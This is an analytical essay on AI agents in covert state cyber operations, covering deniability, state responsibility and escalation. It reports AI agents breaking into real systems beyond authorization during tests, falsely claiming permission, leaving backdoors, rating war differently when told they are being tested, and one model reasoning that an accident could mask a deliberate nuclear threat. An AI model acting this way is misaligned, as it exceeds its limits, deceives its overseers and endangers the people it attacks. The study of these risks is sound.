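As a middle course, an agent could be ordered to follow international law, which forbids some acts by any state, such as most uses of force. The British and American governments both accept that international law applies in cyberspace. But states disagree about how it applies to spying and to interference below the level of force, which covers most gray-zone work, so the agent would need answers to questions that governments have left open.

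Someone would also have to interpret the law. If the government's lawyers had the final word, the agent would be bound by their mistakes. In 2002, the Justice Department secretly advised that the CIA's harsh interrogation methods were legal. A law-following agent that had to accept official opinions would have treated those methods as lawful until the department withdrew the advice. If the agent interpreted the law itself, it would need better judgment than Opus 4.7 showed. When researchers asked that model in a replay whether it was authorized to enter the real company's system, it usually answered yes. When they then asked who had given permission, it acknowledged every time that it had none.

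Legality often depends on facts that an agent cannot see from inside a foreign network. The same intrusion can be lawful or unlawful depending on whether the US president has signed a finding or, in Britain, whether a minister has given an authorization. An agent would have to check that the document was genuine and covered its next action. If it took its operator's word, an official could defeat the safeguard by lying, but someone would have to decide how much of a highly classified document to show an agent that demanded proof.

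These questions remain open. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarizes discussions among more than forty scholars without claiming a consensus. Verifying that an agent follows the law may prove as difficult as choosing which law it should follow. Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 would behave as badly as it did, partly because no test had combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with a task that could not be completed by permitted means. An intelligence service would need to test its agents under that combination, because they would often face it.

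## Do AI agents make state operations easier to deny?

AI agents probably help a state keep the public unsure who ran an operation, and they let leaders claim, sometimes truthfully, that they never chose a particular act. They are less useful for denying an operation to a capable adversary, because they need written instructions and usually leave detailed records. They hardly help a state avoid responsibility under international law when its own agency runs them, since a state answers for its agencies even when they disobey orders. The claim that an agent exceeded its orders is more likely to succeed when the government only sponsors the group that used it.

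### Who the denial is for

A government may want to deny an operation to the adversary it targeted, or to the public at home and abroad. Its leaders may also want to deny to their own legislature that they knew about it. *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) traces the idea of plausible deniability to 1948, when the US National Security Council wanted planners to design covert operations so that the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" if they were uncovered. Presidents also used deniability at home by letting CIA officers take the blame.

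A denial can work on one audience and fail on another because each has different evidence. An adversary's intelligence service can use intercepted messages and its own spies, and doesn't have to prove its case in public. The public mostly hears competing statements from governments, companies and journalists. Legislators can demand documents and question officials, but only if they know what to ask about. In the Iran-Contra affair, officials in Tehran knew they were buying American missiles, while the congressional intelligence committees heard nothing for ten months.

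### Why weak denials can still be useful

Cormac and Aldrich, two British scholars of intelligence, argue that convincing denials were rare even during the Cold War. They distinguish between whether a government's role is apparent and whether the government acknowledges it, which most definitions treat as the same thing. Many operations were apparent but unacknowledged. For example, American newspapers reported before the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961 that the CIA was training Cuban exiles. President Nasser of Egypt also knew about Britain's secret campaign against Egyptian interests in Yemen, and sent the people in charge of it a Christmas card.

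British officials in the 1960s distinguished "untraceable" operations from "deniable" ones. In an untraceable operation, nobody could prove Britain's role, and ideally nobody would suspect it. In a deniable one, there might be decent evidence of Britain's role, but ministers thought they could still deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations.

Barely hidden operations can be useful because the other side knows who is behind them. In 2007 Israel bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria without admitting it. The strike could deter Iran only if Iran did not believe Israel's denials. Silence can also help both sides avoid escalation. Dozens of Russians died fighting US-backed forces in Syria in February 2018, and Cormac and Aldrich say the lack of acknowledgement helped defuse the crisis.

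They accept that their evidence comes from operations that became known. It shows that a state can gain from an operation after it is exposed, but not how often the state would have gained more from complete secrecy. They also warn that rumor and ambiguity make covert action harder to control and can raise tension over time.

AI agents could reduce the value of a barely hidden operation, because the adversary might mistake it for a malfunction. IGCC's *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond* describes "unclaimed coercion," in which a state harms an adversary to show resolve while denying involvement or staying silent, and gives Russia's 2007 cyber attacks on Estonia as an example. If Estonia had attributed the attacks to a faulty agent, it would have learned little about Russia's resolve.

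### What agents can hide

People often give operations away by talking to journalists, defecting, or traveling under false names that investigators later uncover. In *Crisis of Secrecy*, de Buchet (2025) argues that journalists and other outsiders using public data have made many Russian denials implausible. In one example, Russian officers traveled on consecutively numbered passports, so identifying one officer helped expose others.

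AI agents need no passports, and replacing most of an operation's officers with them leaves fewer people who might leak. This advantage is largest for hacking and online influence, where the work is already remote. But the known campaigns still needed people to build the system, rent servers and choose goals. Each of the few remaining people may also have access to the agents' complete records, so a single leak could reveal more.

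Agents can also make it harder for investigators to recognize a hacking group by its habits. A group that writes its own malware tends to reuse code, which links one attack to the next. But if many governments and criminals use the same agent program and the same open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), the agent's behavior does little to help investigators identify who is using it, as with Hermes in the Taiwanese and Thai cases.

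As AI agents spread among criminals, governments can also blame criminals more believably for state operations, because more criminals have the skills that once pointed to a state. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2026) models a government that can reach its goal openly or by secret means that its audience dislikes and may not detect. A cover story helps the government by giving the audience another explanation for the result.

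But a service that uses shared software can still leave clues. It may keep using the same servers, working hours and instructions, and its choice of targets may reveal what it wants to know. The Simplified Chinese notes in the Taiwan files are a weaker clue, because an agent can easily write notes in any language. An investigator who relied on them could blame the wrong country, which could then face retaliation.

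After an operation is exposed, influence agents could help a government keep denying it by spreading many other explanations. Cormac and Aldrich note that Western news outlets respectfully reported Moscow's denials about Ukraine in 2014, despite ample evidence of Russian military involvement. This kind of confusion works mainly on the public, as Ukraine's government already knew who was fighting its soldiers.

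### Claiming that it was an accident

A government caught using an AI agent in an attack could admit that the agent was its own but claim that nobody intended the attack. This would have sounded like a poor excuse before 2026, but a foreign ministry could now say that its agent escaped from a training exercise and cite the break-ins that occurred during AI companies' tests as precedent.

A government that blames an operation on its AI agent's mistake gives up the simpler denial that it was involved at all. It cannot easily switch to this excuse after first denying involvement. It also has to explain why it had a hacking agent and what it had told the agent to do.

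OpenAI and Anthropic could make a convincing case because they disclosed the incidents and had records to support their accounts. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* advises companies to keep evidence of what an agent was authorized to do, what instructions it received and what it did. A spy agency would need the same evidence to prove that an incident was an accident, but showing it could also expose the agency's methods, other targets and real purpose. If the agency refused, the other side would have only the agency's word that it was an accident.

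An adversary can also check whether the sponsor's claim of an accident fits the attack. An agent that attacked by accident should sometimes hit targets that are useless to its sponsor. If the agent copied only documents about an upcoming negotiation, and the sponsor's diplomats then seemed to know their contents, the claim would be hard to believe.

Repetition weakens the excuse too. Suppose one in ten intrusions by a state's agents really is an accident. If the accidents were independent, the chance that five intrusions in a row were accidents would be 1 in 100,000. They would not be fully independent, because copies of the same agent tend to make the same mistakes. A run of real accidents is therefore more likely with agents than with people. But after the first two or three, the government knows about the fault and is choosing to keep running the agent.

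The excuse will work best on an adversary that already wants to avoid a confrontation. Its leaders can accept it in public, as both sides accepted silence in Syria, while their intelligence service still believes the attack was deliberate.

### The records agents leave

Cold War presidents could approve an operation with a hint, but an AI agent needs its goal in writing. Those written instructions may be the clearest evidence of what its operators intended. A president can still hint to the official who writes them, so putting the goal in writing weakens deniability more for that official than for the president.

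Agents also tend to record their work, partly because they need notes to continue a long task. The files that Dream found in the Taiwan case probably contained more information than an investigator would get from one captured officer, who may know only part of an operation. A careful service can delete its files, but the agent needs some of them while it is working, and deleting everything would leave the service's commanders unable to check what happened.

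If the agent runs on a company's service, the company may have its own records, which the operators cannot delete. Anthropic used such records to reconstruct the 2025 campaign, and OpenAI used its own to read the Russian influence operators' reports to their superior. An outside investigator who saw only what those operators published would have learned much less about who was in charge.

Provider records are more persuasive to the provider's own government than to the public. The company can share them privately with that government, which can compare them with secret intelligence. The public usually gets a summary without the underlying evidence, as with the 2025 campaign, so an accused government can dismiss the accusation as an American company's opinion.

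Investigators might also learn to recognize an agent by its behavior, such as the order in which it tries things or how it names files. This would work best against an intelligence service that had trained its own model or written unusual instructions. If the agent were widely used, its behavior would identify the product but not which of its thousands of users was responsible. Operators could also change the agent's behavior by switching models, which is quicker than retraining a team of hackers.

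### Hosted and privately run models

How much evidence leaves the operator's hands depends largely on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | Who can see the agent's work | What this does to deniability |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign company's service | The company, and any government it informs | The company can identify suspicious accounts, ban them and publish what it saw. |
| A domestic company's service | The company, which its government may be able to silence | Outsiders see little unless the company leaks or someone hacks it. |
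| A commercial model on the government's own network | Normally only the government | The supplier knows it sold the model, but not what the agent did. |
| An open-weight model on the operators' own computers | Only the operators, if they protect their files | There is no supplier to expose them, and many other people have the same model. |

Operators who use a foreign service can hide behind false accounts, and the company may take weeks to notice them. They still risk detection, which they could avoid by running a model themselves, as the Malian authorities eventually did.

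The US government can already use a commercial model without giving the model's maker such records. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would be a poor source of evidence about a secret American operation that used Claude.

Running an open-weight model privately gives a state the best chance of staying hidden, but it may have to accept a less capable agent and more work for its own engineers. Even then, the agent has to connect to the target from somewhere, and the victim may record those connections. Private operation mainly removes evidence of who gave the orders, which helps the state deny the operation publicly more than it helps against an adversary with its own spies.

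### When the law treats an agent's act as the state's

Investigators use "attribution" to mean working out who carried out an attack. In international law, it means deciding whether an act counts as the act of a state. The main guide is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, which a UN body of legal experts completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as statements of existing law. Three matter most here:

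- Article 4 covers state organs, such as ministries, armed forces and intelligence services. Their official conduct counts as the state's.
- Article 7 keeps the state responsible when an organ acts officially but exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions.
- Article 8 covers private people and groups. Their conduct counts as the state's if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control.

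A victim must also show that the act broke an international obligation. This is difficult for spying, because states disagree about whether and when it is unlawful. If both conditions hold, the responsible state owes reparation. The victim may also take countermeasures, temporarily suspending some of its own obligations toward that state to make it comply.

The articles assume that people act for states. Boutin (2023), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, takes seriously the objection that an autonomous system's act may involve no human conduct to attribute to a state. An operator who has no real chance to intervene has arguably done nothing. She answers that officials' earlier decision to deploy the system and set its limits is human conduct, and that it contributed to the harm. She concludes that there is no gap in state responsibility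 for the military AI now in prospect.

Pacholska (2022), in *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction*, proposes that the law could instead treat weapons that can rewrite their own rules of operation as agents of the state, much like its organs. Boutin is wary of such ideas because they could imply that machines have legal or moral standing of their own. The government would be responsible under either approach.

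### An agency's own agent

Suppose an intelligence service tells an agent to copy files from a foreign energy ministry. The agent also enters a hospital's network and disables its patient records. The government says, truthfully, that it had forbidden the agent to interfere with hospitals.

Under Articles 4 and 7, a state cannot avoid attribution by claiming that an operation went beyond its instructions. The International Law Commission writes that a state "cannot take refuge behind" its own laws or the instructions it gave. It quotes the Spanish government's 1898 explanation that otherwise, in most cases, there would be "no practical way of proving" whether someone had acted on orders. This reason applies even more strongly to an AI agent with secret orders.

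The Commission also cites a case in which two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French citizen named Caire, then took him to a barracks and shot him. An international claims commission held Mexico responsible, even assuming the officers had exceeded their powers, because they had used their official status and the means that came with it. An intelligence agency's AI agent likewise uses the servers, stolen logins and software that the agency gave it.

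A state is not responsible for what officials do in their private lives, but software running on an agency's servers has no obvious equivalent of a private life. The government would have a better argument if another state had hijacked the agent and used it to attack the hospital, because it could then argue that the act was not its own at all.

A state might also plead force majeure, a defense for unforeseen events beyond its control that make it impossible to comply with an obligation. Under Article 23, this defense fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation or if the state had accepted the risk. A government that deploys a hacking agent after the incidents of 2026 could hardly claim it didn't foresee that the agent might attack the wrong organization. Those incidents weaken the legal defense, even though they make an accident more believable to the public.

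Disobeyed orders can still affect whether an act broke a rule. If a rule forbids only intentional damage, an accident may not break it. The UN's voluntary, non-binding norm on critical infrastructure covers only intentional damage.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model treaty clause that would unintentionally strengthen the government's position. The paper correctly argues that Article 4 governs a state's own systems. But its clause would free a state from responsibility if the state could show that the system had scored above a threshold for meaningful human control and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. Article 7 allows no such escape from attribution. None of the 11 real operations in the study reaches the threshold on the paper's own illustrative scores, so few governments could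 use the defense at present. Governments could still try, and each would have an incentive to rate its own controls generously.

### A contractor's agent

If a private company runs the agent, the first question is the company's legal status. Under Article 5, the company's conduct counts as the state's if the law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority and it is acting in that role. Article 7 then applies, so the conduct again counts as the state's even if the company exceeded its orders.

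The US program of August 2026 could raise the question of whether Article 5 applies, because spying on and disrupting foreign criminal groups is normally government work. But the companies' authority comes from a presidential memorandum and a contract, and lawyers could dispute whether those are enough.

If Article 5 does not apply, Article 8 might. The written approval that the US program requires for each operation is good evidence that a company acted on the state's instructions. A dispute would then be about what the agent did beyond the approved plan. The Commission asks whether the extra act was "really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it". If an agent disables a hosting company's whole server to stop one criminal website, the wider damage is probably incidental. If the agent empties an unrelated bank account to rent more computers, the government could argue that this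 clearly went beyond the mission.

A state's legal responsibility for an operation depends partly on how closely it supervises it. A state that gives lawful instructions to people outside its organs is not generally responsible if they carry them out unlawfully. But if it has effective control of the operation, their acts count as its own even when they ignore particular instructions. A government that closely monitors a contractor's AI agent and can redirect it is therefore more likely to be held responsible than one that approves a plan and doesn't monitor how it is carried out. This gives officials a legal reason to supervise less, even though doing so may lead to more harm.

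### A loosely sponsored group's agent

A government has the best chance of avoiding responsibility for a group's actions when it supports the group without running its operations. The leading case concerns the contras, the rebels whom the United States supported in Nicaragua. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for everything the contras did. To make the United States responsible for the contras' violations, Nicaragua would have had to show that it had "effective control" of the operations during which they took place, not just general control over a force that depended on it.

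Suppose a state gives a hacking group money, servers and an agent built on an open-weight model, and encourages the group to attack a rival state. The group tells the agent to disrupt the rival's transport companies, and the agent also shuts down an ambulance service. Because the sponsor did not direct the attack, it can argue that it never controlled the operation, and it may win under the *Nicaragua* test. The agent's autonomy helps the sponsor's case because even the group did not choose to target the ambulance service.

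The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later used a looser test, "overall control," which includes helping to plan and supervise a group's military operations. The sponsor would find that test harder to escape. But the tribunal was deciding when the law of international armed conflict applied, and the Commission treats that as a separate question from state responsibility.

A state is legally responsible for what criminals or other outsiders do on its specific orders. RUSI's *Covert Wars, Criminal Gangs, and the ‘New Threat’ Environment* describes a murder-for-hire plot against an Iranian dissident that led to US charges against three people in January 2024. According to RUSI, Iran's intelligence ministry developed the plot. If the ministry instructed the people involved, their conduct counts as Iran's under Article 8.

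The sponsor would also be responsible under Article 11 to the extent that it publicly adopts the attack as its own. Even if it does not, its gifts to the group may break a separate obligation. Just Security adds that international law arguably requires states to take care, including against malfunctions, when they let people develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. That duty would cover a state that knew about the group and did nothing, but states dispute its scope.

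The articles do not address a sponsor that keeps control of the software but lets the group choose the targets. If an intelligence service can change the agent's goals or switch it off remotely, a victim could argue that the service controls the operation, regardless of who gave the last instruction. A sponsor seeking deniability would want to give up that control, but would then have no way to stop the agent if it acted in ways the sponsor did not intend.

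### NotPetya and three levels of attribution

These legal rules apply only after someone has established the facts. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes establishing them at three separate levels, so that proof at one level is not mistaken for proof at another. It applies these levels to NotPetya, self-spreading malware that hit Ukraine in 2017 and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage across 65 countries.

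| Level | What investigators must establish | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Which state's system carried out the attack | Resolved. A 2020 US indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers cited reused code and infrastructure from earlier operations. |
| Operational | Which unit or commander configured and activated it | No public record shows who authorized it to spread beyond Ukraine. |
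| Command | Whether the commander knew, or should have known, what it would do and failed to prevent unlawful use | Unknown, for the same reason. |

The division is useful because governments often say "Russia did it" without specifying what they have proved. It also shows where an AI agent creates doubt. Investigators could prove that a state's AI agent disabled a hospital without knowing whether an officer or the agent chose the target.

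But the operational level requires a documented authorization, which states rarely publish for secret operations, so a denial could survive at this level almost indefinitely. An indictment naming six officers has already partly identified who was involved, though no court has tested the charges. The missing authorization does not matter much for the state's own responsibility. If Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, its spread is Russia's act under Articles 4 and 7, whether or not anyone in Moscow wanted it to leave Ukraine.

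Attribution may also become harder at the technical level. The evidence in the NotPetya case depended on a group reusing its own tools. If the group had used an open-weight model to write new code for each attack, investigators would have had fewer links to its earlier work and might have depended more on spies, intercepted messages or a mistake with the files.

Agents offer the most protection at the command level, which concerns individuals. Malik and colleagues take their test from the rules on commanders' criminal liability for crimes such as war crimes, so it would not cover most peacetime hacking. They point out that an international appeals court ruled that knowing of a risk, however low, was not enough to make a commander liable; the commander needed information that gave notice of the crimes. The International Criminal Court's statute is stricter for military commanders, who can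 be liable if they "should have known". Even so, an agent may finish its attack before anyone receives a warning.

A leader can make a similar argument to a legislature. A US president who signed a finding authorizing the operation cannot credibly deny it to the intelligence committees, but can say that nobody in the government chose the hospital. This may be true if the agent had a broad mandate. The committees could ask whether earlier logs had shown the agent entering medical networks, and whether anyone had told the president. Leaders who want to keep this defense therefore have a reason to avoid receiving the logs.

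## Could covert operations run by AI agents escalate into open conflict?

They could, though states have broken into one another's networks for decades and no known cyber operation has started a war. But people chose nearly all of those operations and mostly kept them mild. Agents could make operations more numerous, faster and harder to predict, and a government might not know what its own agents had done. The danger is greatest if an operation kills people, or goes wrong when two states are already close to fighting.

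### Why hacking has rarely led to fighting

In their 2019 Cato Institute paper *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, Valeriano and Jensen examined 272 documented cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. In 89 cases, about a third, the victim responded with a cyber operation within a year. Of those responses, 54 were minor, such as defacing a website. Responses were rarely more severe than the original operation, and some victims chose sanctions or indictments instead of a cyber response.

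Most operations also do little damage. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes a later version of the same dataset, which covers 433 incidents. Of these, 61 percent were espionage, 28 percent were simple disruption, and only 10.7 percent involved more serious attempts to degrade the target's systems.

Hacking can take the place of force. After Turkey shot down a Russian warplane, a wave of traffic overloaded Turkish banks and government websites, and Valeriano and Jensen point out that this was better than Russian missiles. Healey and Jervis (2020) call this effect "pressure release". They argue that it works best in relative peace, and that cyber operations become more dangerous as war approaches.

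These figures include only operations that became public. Because they count responses in cyberspace, they also provide little direct evidence about military retaliation. The best-known case of bombing in response to hacking is Israel's strike in May 2019 on a building that it said housed Hamas hackers. Israel and Hamas were already exchanging airstrikes and rockets.

Surveys suggest that the American public also treats cyberattacks differently from other attacks. According to The Washington Post, Kreps and Schneider surveyed about 1,000 people, many of whom opposed even digital retaliation for a cyberattack that did as much damage as an airstrike. Schneider (2018) outlined the design in a briefing. The survey used nine scenarios about an attack on a US power plant, varying the means (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and the effects, such as economic losses or deaths, to allow comparisons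 between attacks that differed only in their means.

Farrell and Glaser suggest in *The Role of Effects, Saliencies and Norms in U.S. Cyberwar Doctrine* that people may see the line between hacking and bombing as a natural stopping point. Dropping a bomb in response to a hack would then look like an escalation even if both did the same damage.

Other surveys have found similar results. In an experiment reported in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), about 52 percent of 800 participants chose to de-escalate a crisis and only 18 percent chose offensive cyber operations. A poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 85 percent of Americans supported sanctions in response to cyberattacks, 59 percent supported cyber retaliation, and a still substantial 41 percent supported airstrikes on the other country's military. Kreps and Das found in *Warring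 from the virtual to the real* that support for airstrikes rises sharply if a cyberattack kills Americans.

### How secrecy has kept conflicts limited

In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that rival states sometimes keep each other's secrets to avoid a larger war. Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones in the Korean War. The US government found out but kept quiet for about half a century, according to Lawfare's review of the book. If the American public had learned that Soviet airmen were shooting down Americans, it might have demanded a response that neither government wanted.

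H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* explains that a rival that discovers a covert intervention may take its secrecy as a sign that the intervention will stay limited. But Carson acknowledged in an interview with E-International Relations that secrecy can also encourage more foreign involvement by making it safer.

Carson's argument depends on each government knowing roughly what its own forces are doing and being able to restrain them. Soviet commanders kept their pilots away from territory held by UN forces so that none would be captured. A government that gives an AI agent a broad mandate might not be able to impose such a limit, or might learn too late that the agent had crossed it.

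Private companies also make it harder for two governments to stay silent about an attack. Reports by Dream and the Financial Times would have exposed the attack on Taiwan even if both the victim and the attacker had wanted to hide it.

Hacking may also be a poor way to signal restraint. Schneider's briefing reported no evidence from wargames that cyber operations send effective signals, partly because actions are hard to link to their effects.

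### What the record cannot rule out

Unwritten rules have helped prevent escalation so far. An essay on cyber escalation in War on the Rocks partly credits deterrence and "tacit bargaining", in which rivals learn from each other's behavior which acts would provoke retaliation. An experienced officer may know that a particular ministry is off limits even if no order covers it. An AI agent will not reliably know this unless someone writes it down.

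The risk of escalation also depends on the number of operations. If each one independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of provoking a military response, there would be a 76 percent chance of seeing none in 272 operations, so the record is quite compatible with a risk of that size. With ten times as many operations, the chance of seeing none would drop to about 7 percent. The real increase in risk could be much smaller, because many of the extra operations would probably be minor. But a good record over a few hundred operations cannot show that several thousand would be safe.

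### Spying that looks like preparation for an attack

Ben Buchanan describes a "cybersecurity dilemma" in which a state breaks into a rival's networks to learn what threats it faces. If the rival discovers the intrusion, it cannot tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack, because both require similar access. If it assumes the worst, it may break into the first state's networks in response. Each side's attempt to protect itself then makes the other feel less safe.

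*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) concludes that preparing for cyber conflict could cause unintended escalation in a crisis between the United States and China, though leaders on both sides might choose to avoid it. Official US policy recognized the problem, but the paper argues that changes in US strategy shortly before 2020 might have made it worse.

In peacetime, a discovery of this kind need not lead to fighting. In February 2024, US agencies announced that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon were inside the networks of American infrastructure, preparing to disrupt it in a crisis. The government issued warnings and tried to remove the hackers. If it had made the same discovery while Chinese ships were surrounding Taiwan, it would have had less time to respond and more reason to assume that an attack was coming.

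Agents could make such discoveries more common, because they look for whatever route works. An agent with orders to find a rival's negotiating position might enter an electricity company only because the company shares a supplier with the foreign ministry. It might also leave itself a way back in, as Claude did in the 2025 campaign. To the company's defenders, the intrusion would look much like preparation to cause a blackout.

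The agent's government might want to reassure the rival that it was only spying. To do so truthfully, the government would have to know that the agent was in the network and what the agent had left there.

### Damage, deaths and the wrong culprit

An agent could also cause far more damage than its operators wanted. Past accidents of this kind have not led to war. NotPetya did damage worldwide, and the US responded with sanctions and indictments. That suggests governments will tolerate a great deal of economic damage without using force. The surveys suggest that force would be more likely if people died. An agent that shut down a hospital's systems during a crisis could therefore be more dangerous than one that wiped half a million office computers.

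A victim might also retaliate against the wrong state. In 2018, Russian hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea and planted clues that pointed to North Korea. Investigators saw through the deception, and no state attacked North Korea in response. They had time to check because the attack did limited damage and no war was imminent. If many states use the same agent software, investigators may need more time to identify an attacker, and leaders under attack may press them for a faster answer.

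A government can make a similar mistake about its own target. If officials running the August 2026 program wrongly presume that a criminal group is independent of a foreign government, a company's agent could disable servers that the government's intelligence service relies on. That service may then see the operation as a U.S. attack on its state.

### Exchanges faster than leaders can follow

If both sides used agents that could retaliate without human approval, several rounds of retaliation could take place before any leader heard of them. Something similar happened on US stock markets on May 6, 2010, when automated trading helped to drive prices down steeply before most of them recovered within the hour. Exchanges could cancel many of the worst trades afterwards, but a government could not reverse the effects of a blackout in the same way.

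This danger depends on officials giving agents authority to retaliate, and no government has publicly said it has done so. But a War on the Rocks essay on US Cyber Command says that operations that could help in a crisis within hours instead take weeks or months, and it recommends "pushing authority down" to the people who can use it. A commander who must respond within minutes has a reason to pass some of that authority on to software.

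Wargames with human players suggest that fear could have the same effect. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a game about cyber and nuclear weapons with 580 players. Players who worried that their nuclear systems were vulnerable to hacking did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, but the vulnerability encouraged some to delegate decisions in advance or automate them.

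### Small acts that look like a campaign

Suppose three agencies each run AI agents against the same rival. One copies files from the rival's ports, another maps its banks, and a third tests fake personas on its soldiers. Each operation is minor, and a different official approved each one. The rival's analysts see all three in the same week and conclude that someone is preparing for war.

Covert operations run by people could also escalate into open conflict, but human operators are too few to start hundreds of operations at once. AI agents could do so without any official deciding to increase the pressure. States have mostly responded in proportion to each operation, and it is unclear what a proportionate response to 300 small intrusions would be. The victim might reasonably judge the intrusions by their combined effect rather than one by one.

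In 2019, Valeriano and Jensen warned that the more aggressive policy the US adopted in 2018 could frighten rivals and start a cycle of retaliation, even if each side thought it was acting defensively. No war is known to have grown out of that policy, which counts somewhat against the warning. But people still planned and approved operations under the policy, so its record may be weaker evidence about operations run by AI agents.

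### Speed, intensity and control

Hackers have also faced practical limits on how much trouble they can cause quickly. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), argues that they must trade off three things:

- speed, meaning the time from starting an operation to producing an effect;
- intensity, meaning how severely it affects each target and how many targets it reaches;
- control over the systems they have entered and over the effects they cause there.

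Improving one tends to worsen the others. Hackers who hurry have less time to learn how a system works, so they make more mistakes. Entering more systems makes them more likely to be discovered. To avoid accidental damage, they need more time to study their targets and usually have to accept a smaller effect.

Maschmeyer tested the theory on five Russian operations against Ukraine. Two of them, NotPetya and BadRabbit, are useful to compare because the same group carried out both with largely the same code.

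| | NotPetya, June 2017 | BadRabbit, October 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to develop | About 6 months | About 12 months |
| How it spread | Automatically | Mostly through a fake software update that victims had to install |
| Reach | An estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine alone | About 200 targets in four countries |
| Reversible? | No | Yes |
| Effect | Cut Ukraine's GDP by about 0.5 percent | Brief, minor disruption |

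NotPetya was faster and did more damage, but it went out of control and even hit Rosneft, Russia's state-owned oil company. BadRabbit did not spread by itself and caused little collateral damage. Maschmeyer treats this as improved control, but 65 percent of BadRabbit's victims were in Russia, so its makers seem to have had poor control over who was affected.

Healey (2022) argues that Maschmeyer overlooks several factors in concluding that cyber operations have limited value. Maschmeyer (2022) replies that the trade-off applies in any strategic context, and that operations become less effective as their goals become more important and urgent. If he is right, a government will be most tempted to give up control in a crisis, when losing it is most dangerous.

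Agents can study many networks at once and write new code in minutes, so a state could attack more targets and tailor an attack to each one without spending months on it.

AI agents might even improve control. Unlike NotPetya, which could not distinguish one owner's computer from another's, an agent can read the files, recognize them as patient records and stop. An agent that did this reliably would ease the trilemma considerably, because it could act quickly on many targets and still avoid harming unintended ones.

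The 2026 tests suggest that agents are not yet that reliable. Claude Mythos 5 had strong evidence that it was attacking real systems but carried on. For now, states that use agents seem to gain speed and scale largely by giving up control. Unlike a worm, which goes wrong because its makers misjudged how fixed code would spread, an agent can go wrong by choosing an action its makers never considered. More testing and closer supervision would restore some control but take up the time the agent was supposed to save.

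Escalation into open conflict remains a prediction, because the best-documented state operations using AI agents have copied data. No public case shows what happens when a state uses agents for large-scale disruption.

### What happens when language models play at war

Researchers have also tested whether the models themselves tend to escalate. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of fictional countries. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated at first, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks.

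Those models are now long out of date, but *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used the newer GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

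At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only once by deliberate choice. Even when losing, none of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and at most they reduced the level of violence.

GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game. With one, it used them every time and won 75 percent of games. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

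The game also included accidents, which are relevant to covert operations. The software occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew. This happened at least once in 86 percent of games and caused the other two all-out nuclear wars. Opponents could not distinguish accidents from deliberate attacks, and some models tried to exploit the confusion. Claude reasoned that its own accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat, because the rival would see both as part of one strategy.

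Human players might have done some of the same things. According to Payne's summary, a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. There seems to be no similar comparison from 2026. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, report on 394 games with 1,090 players, but all the players were people and the rules were different, so their results cannot serve as a baseline for Payne's.

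Small changes in wording also affect how warlike a model appears. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios. The average rating was about 21, but it fell to about 7 when he added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. The added sentence also changed which factor mattered most in the ratings, from the chance of success (for 17 of the 20 models) to civilian deaths (for 12).

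Two other studies also found that models' behavior depended on how the task was worded. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that all eight models escalated more when the instructions emphasized coercion, and that stressing legal norms strongly reduced escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine engaged when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

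A result from one wargame is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would recommend war to a real government, and even weaker evidence of how a hacking agent would behave. The models in these games are told that they are leading a country in a crisis, and they choose from a list of actions that includes war. A hacking agent chooses whether to try another password or enter a supplier's network, and may have no information that a crisis is under way. It could start a conflict without making any choice like those in the games.

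The games are more useful for studying how governments might respond to an intrusion. If governments ask language models to interpret an intrusion and suggest a response, Payne's results give them reason to worry about models that cannot recognize an accident and never recommend a concession. The break-ins during the 2026 tests are better evidence about the hacking agent itself, because those agents were working on real networks.

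### Expiry dates and forbidden targets

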